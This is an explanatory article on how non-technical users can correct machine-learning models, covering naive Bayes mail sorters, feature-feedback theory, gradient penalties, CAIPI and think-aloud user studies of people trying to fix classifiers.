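# Can non-technical users correct AI models from what the models show them?

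## What correcting a model asks of a lay user

Machine-learning models learn rules from examples, and some of those rules are wrong. A spam filter learns from one person's mail, a film recommender from what someone watched last month, and a diagnostic aid from thousands of old scans. The people who encounter the mistakes are mostly lay users, who have no training in machine learning or programming but may know the subject far better than any engineer. Researchers have studied for about 25 years whether lay users can correct a model. Doing so takes several different abilities, as a small example shows.

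Suppose a woman follows hockey and baseball, and her mail program sorts messages about each sport into its own folder. When a friend emails to offer her season tickets behind the goalie, the program wrongly puts the message in the baseball folder.

The program is a naive Bayes classifier, an old and simple method that treats a message as a bag of words in no order. For every word it keeps, folder by folder, the share of past messages that contain the word. It multiplies those shares for the words in the new message, and the folder with the larger product wins. Suppose each folder holds 20 messages, with these invented counts:

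| Word | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| season | 6 of 20 (0.30) | 12 of 20 (0.60) |
| tickets | 4 of 20 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| goalie | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 1 of 20 (0.05) |

The product is 0.006 for Hockey and 0.015 for Baseball, so Baseball wins with a probability of 71%. (The full method also counts the words that a message lacks, which this sum ignores, and it weights each folder by its size, which matters only once the sizes differ.)

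### The five steps

To correct this error, the user has to notice it, infer its cause, choose a correction, apply it to the model, and check the result on other messages. Succeeding at one step doesn't guarantee that she will succeed at the next.

A user who looks in the Baseball folder can easily notice a misfiled hockey message because she can recognize what it is about. A patient reading an AI system's assessment of a scan can't recognize a mistake so easily.

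To infer the cause, she needs an explanation, meaning information that comes with an output and bears on how the model reached it. A local explanation covers one output. For the ticket message, it could be three bars showing how strongly each word pushed the model towards Baseball; researchers call such scores feature importance. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general, such as the full list of word weights for both folders. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed 15 studies on repairing language-processing models and found that most used local explanations. They noted that somebody has to go through local explanations example by example, while a global explanation of a complex model can leave out the detail that contains the bug.

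The user builds a mental model of how the sorter works from what she sees, and uses it to predict what the sorter will do. This mental model may be structural (each word counts for or against each folder, and the sorter multiplies the shares) or functional (messages about tickets end up in Baseball). Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, consider a functional model often good enough to work with. But it may miss the underlying cause, which here is that her hockey friends have hardly ever written to her about tickets.

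Then she has to choose a correction. The obvious one is to drag the message into Hockey, which is label feedback, the right answer for one case. Hockey now has 21 messages and one more occurrence of each word in this one, but if the program scored the same message again, Baseball would still win, with 56%. With feature feedback, she changes the weight of one input feature, here a word. If she raises the weight of "goalie" for Hockey from 0.10 to 0.50, Hockey wins with 67%. With concept feedback, she corrects a general idea that the model has wrong, such as by specifying that an offer of tickets is no clue to the sport. This also covers "seats", "row F" and "box office", which she might not think to list. But a naive Bayes sorter can't use an idea directly, so other software must first turn hers into weights or new examples.

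People tend to want to give more than labels. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), an overview of early user studies, describes a 2007 experiment in which Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an e-mail classifier's explanations and let them respond however they liked. Participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, of many kinds. However, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite later work by Ghai and colleagues (2021) in which people, especially lay people, did poorly at correcting explanations numerically, for example by adjusting weights.

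The software does most of the work of getting the correction into the model. It can change the model's parameters directly, change the training data and retrain, or constrain the training itself. The technique matters to the user because, with some techniques, her correction may seem to have no effect. In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) built a mail sorter in which people dragged bars to reset word weights. They chose naive Bayes partly because it keeps a weight almost exactly where the user puts it. A rival technique blends the user's value with the classifier's own, so her change appears not to have been applied.

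Checking is the easiest step to skip. Suppose she had left "goalie" alone and cut "season" for Baseball from 0.60 to 0.10. The ticket message moves to Hockey, so the correction seems to have worked. But any message whose only telling word is "season" now goes to Hockey too, at three to one, and 12 of her 20 baseball messages contain that word. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn of such "local decision pitfalls", where repairs to single predictions add up to a worse model. After every change, the 2009 mail sorter recalculated the predictions for the whole inbox and highlighted the messages whose folder had changed. This offers some protection, but only for the mail she already has. To know whether the sorter does better on new cases, somebody has to test it on messages that weren't used to correct it.

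### Early history

Before interactive tools existed, people with subject knowledge corrected models through machine-learning practitioners. Amershi and colleagues describe biochemists who wanted a taxonomy of proteins. The practitioners would produce a clustering, the biochemists would object that two proteins didn't belong together, and the practitioners would adjust parameters for the next meeting. Interactive machine learning replaces the meetings with a cycle in which a person sees a model's outputs, gives feedback and sees the updated model straight away. Each update is small and changes only one aspect of the model, so somebody with little or no expertise can steer the model by trial and error.

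In the experiments of *Interactive machine learning* (2001), users built classifiers by hand in a two-dimensional visual interface, with no learning algorithm to help them. Even people who didn't know the subject often built good classifiers, as long as a few attributes were enough for the prediction. Standard algorithms did better when many attributes interacted.

Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) with bringing that term into human-computer interaction. Fails and Olsen's tool, Crayons, let a user paint a few strokes on a photograph to mark skin and background, see how the resulting classifier divided up the whole image, and paint more where it had gone wrong. Crayons was meant for designers of camera-based interfaces rather than the general public. Knox's course slides, also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, reproduce a page on which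 Fails and Olsen describe more than 150 features behind each pixel and say they want to spare the designers from having to know about them. Crayons users therefore corrected the classifier's outputs without seeing any reasons for them.

Kulesza and colleagues argued in 2009 that what a mail sorter learns from its user is a program, and that programs need debugging. Such programs are created on the user's own computer, after the specialists have gone, so "the only one present to fix them is the end user". A year later, in *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) complained that spam filters let people tell the algorithm that it was wrong but not why. They proposed an exchange in which the software shows its reasons for a decision and the user corrects them. EluciDebug, a mail prototype with editable explanations, grew out of this work.

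### Whose model changes

In the ticket example, the user corrects her own copy of a model and has the final say on what counts as correct, including whether roller hockey belongs in the Hockey folder.

Correcting one output doesn't necessarily correct the model, though it can feel the same to the user. A person who moves a message by hand in a program that doesn't learn from such moves, or who rewords a prompt until a chatbot gives a better answer, gets a better result but leaves the model unchanged. When a model is shared, one person's correction affects everybody, including people who would have filed the message differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to pool feedback from several people and to let them verify and revise it before the update. Where the bug allows, they think it safer to take feedback from developers or subject experts on the team rather than end users,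 partly because the explanations of a buggy model damage users' trust. That is a sensible precaution for a company, but it excludes the people whom Kulesza and colleagues wanted to equip to correct models.

### Who counts as a lay user

The woman with the mail program is a home user. She knows her own mail, lives with the results and has no deadline. A clinician who corrects a diagnostic model may know no more about machine learning than she does, but has medical knowledge that the developers lack. A crowd worker does small paid tasks on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually has no stake in the model. Pay may also affect how crowd workers do the task. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran nearly the same task with crowd workers, who took 19 minutes on average, and with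 students, who took 24. They suspect that the flat fee rewarded speed.

Non-technical users differ in what they want from an explanation. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), subject experts rely less on local explanations, because they can often decide from the raw data, and more on global ones. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to the labels "layperson" and "end user" for a similar reason, since "end user" may cover doctors, patients and medical staff alike. They would rather record what kind of knowledge a person has (theory, skill with tools, lived experience) and whether it concerns machine learning, the subject of the data, or the setting where people use the system.

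The usual categories of AI users also give lay users little part in correcting models. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a common division into AI experts, data experts and AI novices. The goals for AI experts include debugging and those for data experts include model tuning, while the goals for novices are transparency, trust, bias mitigation and privacy awareness. The established explanation methods are also made for experts, according to *Better Together?* (2024), a study of explanations for novices.

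Few researchers record enough about their participants to show whether they were lay users. Only 34 of the 121 studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reported what participants knew about AI. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 9 of 116 participant groups knew about both the subject and machine learning, but the true number could be higher because most of the studies never assessed knowledge of machine learning. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) had to class unspecified crowd workers and students as lay users for lack of better information. Honeycutt's students came from a computer science department, so they aren't lay users under the definition used here.

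### Understanding, trust and a better model

Even if the woman can now describe correctly how her email sorter works and trusts it more, the sorter may still put next week's hockey mail in the wrong folder.

The 2010 study by Kulesza and colleagues measured students' understanding of a program that supposedly labelled transcripts. Nine students of psychology and human-computer interaction, none with machine-learning experience, read transcripts that a researcher had labelled by hand. The team had then changed 30% of the labels at random. At first almost all the students thought that the program looked for single keywords. After they had worked with explanations, seven mentioned relationships between neighbouring passages and five mentioned probabilities, although they mistook the probabilities for fixed rules. Their understanding had clearly changed, but there was no real model for them to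 improve.

Trust can change independently of accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image detector trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not its accuracy changed. The follow-up by Honeycutt and colleagues kept accuracy at 80% throughout. Their first experiment, with 107 crowd workers and a simulated face detector, found no significant difference in trust, although the abstract reports one, so the firm evidence for the drop comes from the 2020 study. In the text experiments, the researchers told participants who gave feedback that the system was updating between rounds and made them wait 45 seconds, but the system never changed. Both the 144 crowd workers and the 94 students still rated it as more accurate in the last round than in the first, as did the participants in each group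 who gave no feedback. A user's report that a model has improved is therefore weak evidence that it has.

An improved model is the most important outcome here, and it doesn't require the other two. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) in which crowd workers looked at word scores for ten predictions of a topic classifier and picked out words that should not have counted. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. After each of three rounds, it did better on text of a kind it had not trained on. The workers needed to know little more than which words were irrelevant.

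A study's design limits which of these outcomes it can reach. Interviews and paper mock-ups reveal what people believe and would try. A system that only appears to update, like Honeycutt's, isolates users' perceptions but can never show an improvement. Small in-person sessions let researchers see where people get stuck, while crowd experiments provide more participants but less information about who they are. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice, 20 of 22 studies used lay users or crowd workers, and about a third had no real AI system behind them. The weakest designs collect only opinions. Beyond the claim in its title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that in many of the papers that did involve people, researchers asked little more than whether the output seemed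 explainable.

Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni survey, seven used participants whom the researchers selected, some of them with machine-learning knowledge, and three used crowd workers. One didn't report its setting. The other four replaced people with a simulated user, a program that supplies ideal corrections. Experiments with simulated users can show what a model does with good feedback, but not whether a lay user would give it.

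## Theory and simulated users

A non-technical user mostly sees a model's outputs, which often aren't enough to tell which rule the model used. Suppose a model sorts photographs into seabirds and land birds. Of 100 photographs, 95 show seabirds against water or land birds against trees. The other 5 show birds against unexpected backgrounds, such as a gull in a car park. A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would give the same answers for the 95 and differ only on the 5.

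A birdwatcher opens 10 of the 100 photographs at random. The chance that all five oddities are among the 90 she leaves unopened is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96, or about 58%, so more often than not she will see ten sensible answers from a model that may be ignoring the birds altogether. She would have to open 45 photographs to bring the chance of missing all five below 5%. If she does find the gull among the land birds, she knows that the output is wrong but not why, because the asphalt, an odd angle or a shadow on the beak would each explain it.

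Sometimes no amount of checking a model's answers would reveal the rule it uses. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made small images out of 25 coloured squares. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle squares of the top row were all different colours. Neither was true in the other class, so both rules gave the same answer for every image. The network learned the corner rule each time the researchers retrained it, but its answers did not show which rule it was using.

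Real data can mislead in the same way. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that treated asthma as a good sign in pneumonia patients, because the asthmatic patients in its training data had received better care. Correcting such a model takes someone who knows something the data doesn't contain, but a clinician could see this mistake without any knowledge of machine learning.

### What feature feedback adds to labels

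Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, worked out how much such knowledge helps under ideal conditions. In their example, a program is learning to classify animals. Given a seahorse, it answers "mammal" and gives as its reason a similar animal it has already seen, the horse. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. This distinguishing feature only has to separate the group the teacher has in mind for the seahorse from the group she has in mind for the horse. It needn't separate all fish from all mammals, since some mammals live in water too.

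The program keeps a list of rules, each attached to an animal it has been shown. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the program adds a condition to it, so the horse's rule now also requires "doesn't live in water". When no rule fits, the program gives a default answer, and if that is wrong, it starts a new rule with the feature the teacher names.

If the teacher thinks in terms of *m* groups (land mammals, bony fish and so on), the program makes at most *m*² mistakes, however long it runs. Each mistake adds exactly one condition to some rule, and there is at most one rule per group, so at most *m* rules. Each rule starts with one condition, and each further condition permanently excludes at least one of the other *m* − 1 groups, so no rule can have more than *m* conditions. With ten groups, the program makes at most 100 mistakes, whether the animals have 20 features or a million. The method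 can also learn rules of the form "this and this, or that and that", which are computationally intractable to learn from labels alone.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the method without human participants, on a list of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features. A program stood in for the teacher and picked a separating feature at random. In the run they show, the learner made 14 mistakes before it got everything right. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that the user was generating the rules and the learner was merely collecting them. After Dasgupta and colleagues replied, the reviewer still found the learner too passive but accepted that naming a feature isn't much harder than giving a label. The reviewer's last point seems right for a seahorse but is less obvious for an X-ray.

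The *m*² result also assumes a teacher who never errs. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) calls this unrealistic and allows for *k* exceptions, where the teacher's answer doesn't fit her own groups. Up to *s* of these may point to the same wrong feature for the same rule. The ceiling on the learner's mistakes becomes (*m* + *k*)((*s* + 1)(*m* − 1) + *k* + 2). With ten groups and no exceptions, that is 110 mistakes. Five exceptions that all name different features raise it to 375, while five that all name the same feature raise it to 915. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a user with one firm misconception could do more damage than a user who slips at random.

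As a safeguard, their algorithm changes the rule only after the teacher has named a feature more than *s* times. If *s* is 5, she has to make the same correction six times before it has any effect. A real user might well think the program was ignoring her and give up.

Later theory found a wider gap between learning from labels alone and learning with feature feedback, but only when the teacher is perfect. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) constructs a problem that a learner can master after a single mistake if it gets feature feedback, while a learner that gets only labels has no finite limit on its mistakes. The paper also proves that when the teacher errs, no general method makes the learner's excess mistakes negligible in the long run for every problem that is learnable from a perfect teacher. Such methods exist for some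 problems, but it is not yet known what distinguishes them from the rest.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

These proofs concern learners that store explicit rules. A neural network has no list of rules to edit, so the correction has to enter through training. Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and Ross and colleagues write the user's correction into that number:

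$$L = \text{Answers} + \lambda_1 \cdot \text{Reasons} + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{Size}$$

$$\text{Answers} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \qquad \text{Reasons} = \sum_{n,d} (A_{nd}\, g_{nd})^2 \qquad \text{Size} = \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

$$g_{nd} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

Here *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the possible labels, and *d* over the parts of the input *x*, such as pixels. The first term grows when the model gives a low probability *ŷ* to the correct label *y*. The third is a standard penalty that keeps the weights *θ* small. The user's correction is *A*, a grid with a 1 wherever she has marked part of an input as irrelevant and a 0 everywhere else. The factor *g* is the input gradient, which measures how much the model's log probabilities shift when a part of the input changes slightly. Any sensitivity to a part she marked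 adds to the loss, but the product of *A* and *g* is zero for unmarked parts, so the model may use them freely.

An invented example is a tiny bird model with two inputs, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for sea and −1 for land. Version one puts a weight of 3 on the bird and 0 on the background, and version two does the reverse. For a gull over water, both give a 95% probability of "seabird", so their first terms are equal and the label can't separate them. Their third terms are equal too. But if the user has marked the background as irrelevant, the bracket squared is 0 for the version that uses the bird and about 7.4 for the version that uses the background, so training now favours the version that uses the bird.

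Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without a correction, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the squares marked as irrelevant, it scored about 96% on the test, as well as the same network does on ordinary digits. The correction improved accuracy on new cases, but it came from researchers who had added the squares themselves, not from a user who had found them.

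A correction may not need many marked examples. On the coloured squares, the network switched to the other rule after the researchers marked about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough.

An engineer also has to choose λ₁, the strength of the penalty. Practitioners usually tune such settings on data held back from training, but here that data contains the same grey squares, so a model that has learned the wrong rule still scores well on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. The lay user's task is to fill in *A*, which Ross and colleagues admit may be hard when single inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing to her.

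The paper also describes a method that doesn't need *A*. It trains a model, marks whatever that model relied on most as irrelevant, trains a second model that is penalized for using it, and repeats. This produces a set of accurate models that work by different rules, and a subject expert could then choose among them. On the digits, the second model already ignored the squares. Choosing between finished models may suit lay users better than marking pixels, but the paper doesn't test this with people.

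A marked region can also be ambiguous. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a red sports car is highlighted, and the model may be responding to the car, to the fact that it is a sports car, or to its colour. Concept bottleneck models and Clarify, a tool that takes corrections in plain language, are meant to avoid this by having people correct concepts rather than pixels.

### Teaching by extra examples

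*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced CAIPI, which changes the training data but not the loss function. CAIPI gets its explanations from LIME, a method that alters parts of an input many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

In each round, CAIPI picks an example, usually one the model predicts with low confidence, and shows the user the prediction with its explanation. If both are right, she does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies only the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that shouldn't have affected the prediction. CAIPI then makes copies of the example in which only the marked parts vary, gives them the same label and retrains the model on the enlarged training set.

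For a gull over water, the copies would show the same gull in front of random backgrounds, all labeled "seabird". Since the background no longer correlates with the label, using it helps the model less. One option Teso and Kersting list is to replace the marked part with the corresponding part of another training example of the same class, but this would do little for the birds, because the new background would usually be water too.

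In their main test of accuracy, Teso and Kersting used pictures of clothing with the same kind of telltale square in a corner, and a program supplied the corrections. Without corrections, a network scored 48% on test pictures. One extra copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and more copies took it past 85%, its score with the gradient penalty. On the coloured squares, the result depended on the type of model. A classifier that sets most of its weights to zero moved towards whichever rule the corrections favoured. A classifier that spreads its weight over many inputs hardly responded, even though the corrections were perfect, because it could keep using both rules.

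Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods, again without human users. These are the test accuracies for three of them:

| Correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Extra examples, as in CAIPI | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
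| Reward for using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

Of the three datasets, only the skin-lesion pictures are real scientific data, and no method improved accuracy on them. Rewarding the model for using the right region did not help with the clothing pictures. Friedrich and colleagues point out that this reward doesn't necessarily stop a model from using the wrong region as well, and that people generally find it harder to say what is relevant than what isn't.

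They also scored how much the models' explanations still focused on the misleading region. For the digits, the gradient penalty lowered this score from 23 to 0 when they used gradient explanations, but only from 60 to 32 when they used LIME on the same models. Some of the remaining 32 may be noise in LIME. Still, a user who checks her correction with the same kind of explanation that the penalty acts on is likely to overestimate how well it worked.

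The CAIPI paper includes a study with people, but they didn't correct anything. Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep-learning course, so the participants weren't lay users. The students followed a made-up machine as it learned to classify tiny black-and-white images by whether the two top corners were white. They saw three sessions of five rounds each, all with the same images and predictions. The predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. One session had no explanations, another had explanations that converged on the two corners, and a third had explanations that never did.

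Without explanations, 6 of the 17 students (35%) believed that the machine had learned the right rule. When the explanations converged on that rule, 11 did (65%), and when they didn't, 2 did. Similarly, 11 students thought that the machine had learned to classify correctly when they saw no explanations, but only 5 thought so when the explanations stayed wrong, although the machine's answers were the same. So the explanations shifted the students' beliefs about the model in the appropriate direction. In that study an imaginary annotator supplied the labels, and a program made the corrections in the experiments where corrections improved a model. Teso and Kersting never tested a model that people had corrected.

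### Counting the same evidence twice

If explanations can change what people believe, they can also change what people tell a model. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, describe how this goes wrong when a system shows a user a pattern from its training data and then treats her opinion of it as independent evidence. If the pattern was an accident of that data, she may repeat it, and the model becomes more confident in it. The birdwatcher who has seen ten seabirds over water, for example, might sincerely report that water is a good clue.

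Suppose a model that predicts star ratings from product reviews shows the user an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1, that the word "heavy" is relevant. The user has no opinion, so she answers 80%. A system that treats her answer as new evidence multiplies the two odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, even though she has added no information. Daee and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the user combines what she sees with what she knows according to Bayes' theorem. Dividing the odds in her answer by the odds on the screen then leaves only her own contribution. An answer of 80% leaves the model's probability unchanged, while an answer of 90%, or 9 to 1, multiplies the model's odds by 2.25 and raises its probability to 90%.

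They tried this with 48 university students and researchers, whose knowledge of machine learning they don't report, and kept the answers of 45. Participants used sliders to rate how relevant 70 words were for predicting the star ratings of kitchen products. For 23 people the sliders started at zero, and for 22 they started at the model's own estimates. Daee and colleagues then measured the error on 4,649 reviews that the model hadn't trained on:

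| | No feedback | Feedback as given | After removing the model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders start at zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Sliders start at the model's estimates | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Here people did improve a model on new cases, by about 5% with their raw answers and 7% after the adjustment, which helped for all 22 people. Seeing the model's rating also pulled people's answers toward it. The model rated "heavy" at 0.20. People who saw that number gave the word 0.36 on average, and people who didn't gave it 0.52. This is among the ten words with the clearest differences, so the typical effect was smaller. Daee and colleagues' warning about anchoring implies that starting a slider at zero may also bias the answer. They also concede that people don't generally reason as Bayes' theorem prescribes.

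The same problem can make the final check unreliable. If a user keeps adjusting a model until it does better on a held-back set of examples, that set has in effect become training data, and a good score on it is only weak evidence that the model will do well on new cases.

### Simulated users and real ones

Apart from the slider study, every correction in these experiments came from a program or from the researchers. Simulated users are quick and repeatable, and researchers can adjust them. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, starts with a simulated adviser that gives optimal advice and then applies settings for its accuracy, availability and knowledge. But an accuracy setting doesn't specify whether the errors are scattered or all alike, which made the difference between 375 and 915 mistakes in Dasgupta and Sabato's bound.

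Recent simulators of AI assistant users are more lifelike. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator to reproduce 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as withholding criteria, changing them partway through and not answering clarifying questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that what an assistant learned from imperfect simulated users carried over to real ones. However, real participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant. The simulation's model of impatience wasn't designed to capture this pattern, and the paper concludes that tests with people are still necessary.

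The simulated users who correct explanations are much simpler. They always notice the fault, even though CAIPI asks for a correction only when the model's answer is right and nothing looks wrong. They also know the cause, because the researchers planted the grey square or chose which rule should count as correct. And they mark all of the fault and nothing else. Teso and Kersting say in a footnote that they assumed correct and complete corrections for simplicity, and that non-experts' corrections may be incomplete or noisy. They suggest giving less weight to the examples generated from a lay user's corrections, which would limit the harm from bad ones but also weaken the effect of good ones.

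## Observing people as they try to fix a model

Researchers give people a model that makes mistakes, ask them to think aloud as they try to fix it, and record what they say and do. These studies show what people want to tell a model and where they get stuck, for example when they hesitate over which word to change or wonder whether a correction has worked. Simulated users don't have these difficulties. The samples are small, and most of the studies didn't test whether the model improved.

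### Free advice to a mail sorter

*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment with paper mock-ups, in which 13 students without computer science backgrounds looked at printed emails. The emails came from an employee of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. An algorithm had put each one in one of four folders (Personal, Resume, Bankrupt or Enron News), and the students saw its choice together with an explanation. They could write on the printouts, cross things out and spread the pages over a big table. The researchers told them that a "virtual email assistant" needed their help, but the algorithms had sorted all the emails beforehand and never learned from anything the students said.

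Each student spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation. One gave the rule behind the model's choice of folder, for example that any message from a certain sender goes in Resume. Another listed up to five words in the message that counted most towards that folder and up to five that counted most against it. The last showed a similar message from the training data and highlighted words the two messages had in common.

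Nearly everyone could use the rules or keywords to predict where the sorter would put a new message, but only 4 of the 13 could do so with the similar messages. People found the words that counted against a folder confusing, and nobody said anything good about them.

The students had plenty of advice. Amershi and colleagues' figure of about 500 pieces of feedback seems to include every remark that the researchers coded, even praise and expressions of confusion. The criticisms and proposed changes contained 331 suggestions:

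| Suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| Add or drop a word | 53% |
| Change how much a word counts | 12% |
| Read the text differently, such as by treating forms of a word as one | 10% |
| Combine words, such as a first and last name | 5% |
| Use relationships, such as which message this one replies to | 4% |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm itself | 16% |

Stumpf and colleagues estimated how many of these the algorithms could have used. About 27% would have been fairly easy to use, because they concerned words, weights or combinations of words and required only a knowledge of English. Another 24% were of the same kinds but also required common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is likely to appear in a message about a job. The other half would have needed new research. One student wanted a message in Enron News because it came from the company's chairman, and another thought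 that punctuation errors were a sign of personal mail. Both ideas are sensible, but a sorter that only counts words can't use them.

Some complaints were about the explanation rather than the model. One student objected that "points" was the only word two messages had in common. The classifier had used all the words, but the explanation showed only shared words with the highest weights. Someone who corrects a model based on a simplified explanation may be trying to fix a fault the model doesn't have.

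The students were fairly good at judging single messages. They overruled the sorter on 28% of messages, matching the original owner's filing on 22% and differing from it on 6%. After their changes, the filing agreed with the owner's 71–72% of the time under all three kinds of explanation. On the full set of mail, naive Bayes had scored 60% without help and the rule-learning algorithm had scored 75%, so the students may have added nothing to the better algorithm. The owner's filing is an imperfect standard, since he may have misfiled some of his own mail. The students' results describe only the corrected labels, since nobody retrained a model on their advice.

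### Giving a program reasons

In the 2010 study by Kulesza and colleagues, nine students read transcripts with randomly altered labels and explained how a program ought to reason. They talked about phrases more than single words. One said that "Why does" should show that a speaker is looking for information. The students mentioned relationships between words or passages 44 times and chose a label by ruling out the others 34 times. They mentioned the presence of a word or punctuation mark about three times as often as its absence.

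These reasons were much richer than the single keywords that most participants at first thought the program used. People who believe it uses single keywords may offer only those unless the interface has a way to enter something better.

Kulesza and colleagues then built AutoCoder, a real program that learned to label transcripts. Users could highlight the words, phrases or combinations of words that justified a label, even across neighbouring passages, and could delete any of the program's reasons that seemed wrong. The researchers tested it with 74 local students and residents, none of whom had experience with machine-learning algorithms. After a half-hour tutorial, each participant worked for about an hour with two transcripts and two of the program's four versions.

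All four versions let people see and give reasons. One version also showed more about the program's logic, such as which missing words had influenced a label and how many passages each rule could affect. Another showed more about its outputs. A small pie chart beside each passage showed the probability of each possible label, and a pair of bars compared the mix of labels the participant had applied with the mix the program predicted. A third version had all of these additions, and the fourth had none.

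For each participant, the researchers compared a program that had learned only from her labels with one that had also learned from her reasons. They scored each program by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program applies a label where it doesn't belong or leaves it out where it does. With the version that added detail about outputs, the reasons raised the score by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. In the other three versions, the reasons made no significant difference, and many of the participants' changes did more harm than good.

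This is an improved model, at least on average and for one version, although the paper doesn't specify whether participants had already worked on the scored passages. Kulesza and colleagues couldn't tell whether that version succeeded because information about outputs is more useful than information about logic, or because they had designed better displays for it. They suspected that the version that included everything had confused people. The displays also influenced the participants' own judgements. One used the pie chart to decide doubtful cases, and another felt obliged to agree with the program. A third wanted the computer to use the labels equally often and thought this had led them to favour one answer over another.

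### Where people get stuck

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) has the fullest record of people struggling to correct a model. Its participants were 22 students with no computer science background, filmed as they used a mail sorter with draggable word bars. They worked in 11 pairs of friends or acquaintances so that they would naturally talk through what they were doing. They pretended to be colleagues at Enron who shared a mailbox, with 20 messages already in each of five folders and 50 more in the inbox. They had to file the new mail in a way that would also help the sorter with later messages.

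Participants could ask the sorter nine questions, such as "Why won't this message be filed to Systems?" The answers to three of the questions included a chart with a bar for each word, and participants could drag the bars towards "Required" or "Forbidden". The mail contained about 6,000 different words.

In 40 minutes, the average pair filed 16 messages and ran into 29 difficulties, which the researchers call barriers:

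| Barrier | What the person doesn't know | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which word or message to change | 40% |
| Coordination | How a change affects the other predictions | 28% |
| Design | How to go about fixing the sorter at all | 17% |
| Use | Which way to drag a bar, or how far | 12% |
| Understanding | Why the result was a surprise | 3% |

People could adjust the bars fairly easily but didn't know which ones to move. One pair had already changed "interview" and was looking for another word. They rejected "working" because it could appear in anything, then "scheduling" because it might be news, and then "scientist" because it might be personal. About one selection barrier in five led straight to another. Kulesza and colleagues think that someone working alone and unpaid might give up after two or three in a row. Practice within the session didn't help, since barriers were as frequent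 at the end as at the beginning.

The coordination barriers had a more technical cause. If a pair filed a run of messages in Systems, the sorter had plenty of data on that folder but still only 20 messages for Bankruptcy. Many words in a new message about the bankruptcy would rarely have appeared in the Bankruptcy folder, so their shares there would be close to zero, and multiplying by them gave Bankruptcy a very low probability. A few reasonable corrections could therefore send dozens of messages to the wrong folder. This happened repeatedly to pairs who tried to fix one folder at a time.

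The most common request, at 42%, was for concrete advice about which word to change, how far to move it and what would happen as a result. Questions about why the sorter behaved as it did came second, although the researchers had designed the tool mainly to answer those. Participants also complained that the written answers were the same whichever message they asked about.

It is hard to advise users on how to change a model's word weights. Software can calculate how much the weight of "season" must change to put one hockey message in the right folder. But infinitely many other changes would also work for that message, and the calculation doesn't show which would sort next week's mail best. Showing users fewer words would shorten their search, but it might hide a rare word that matters.

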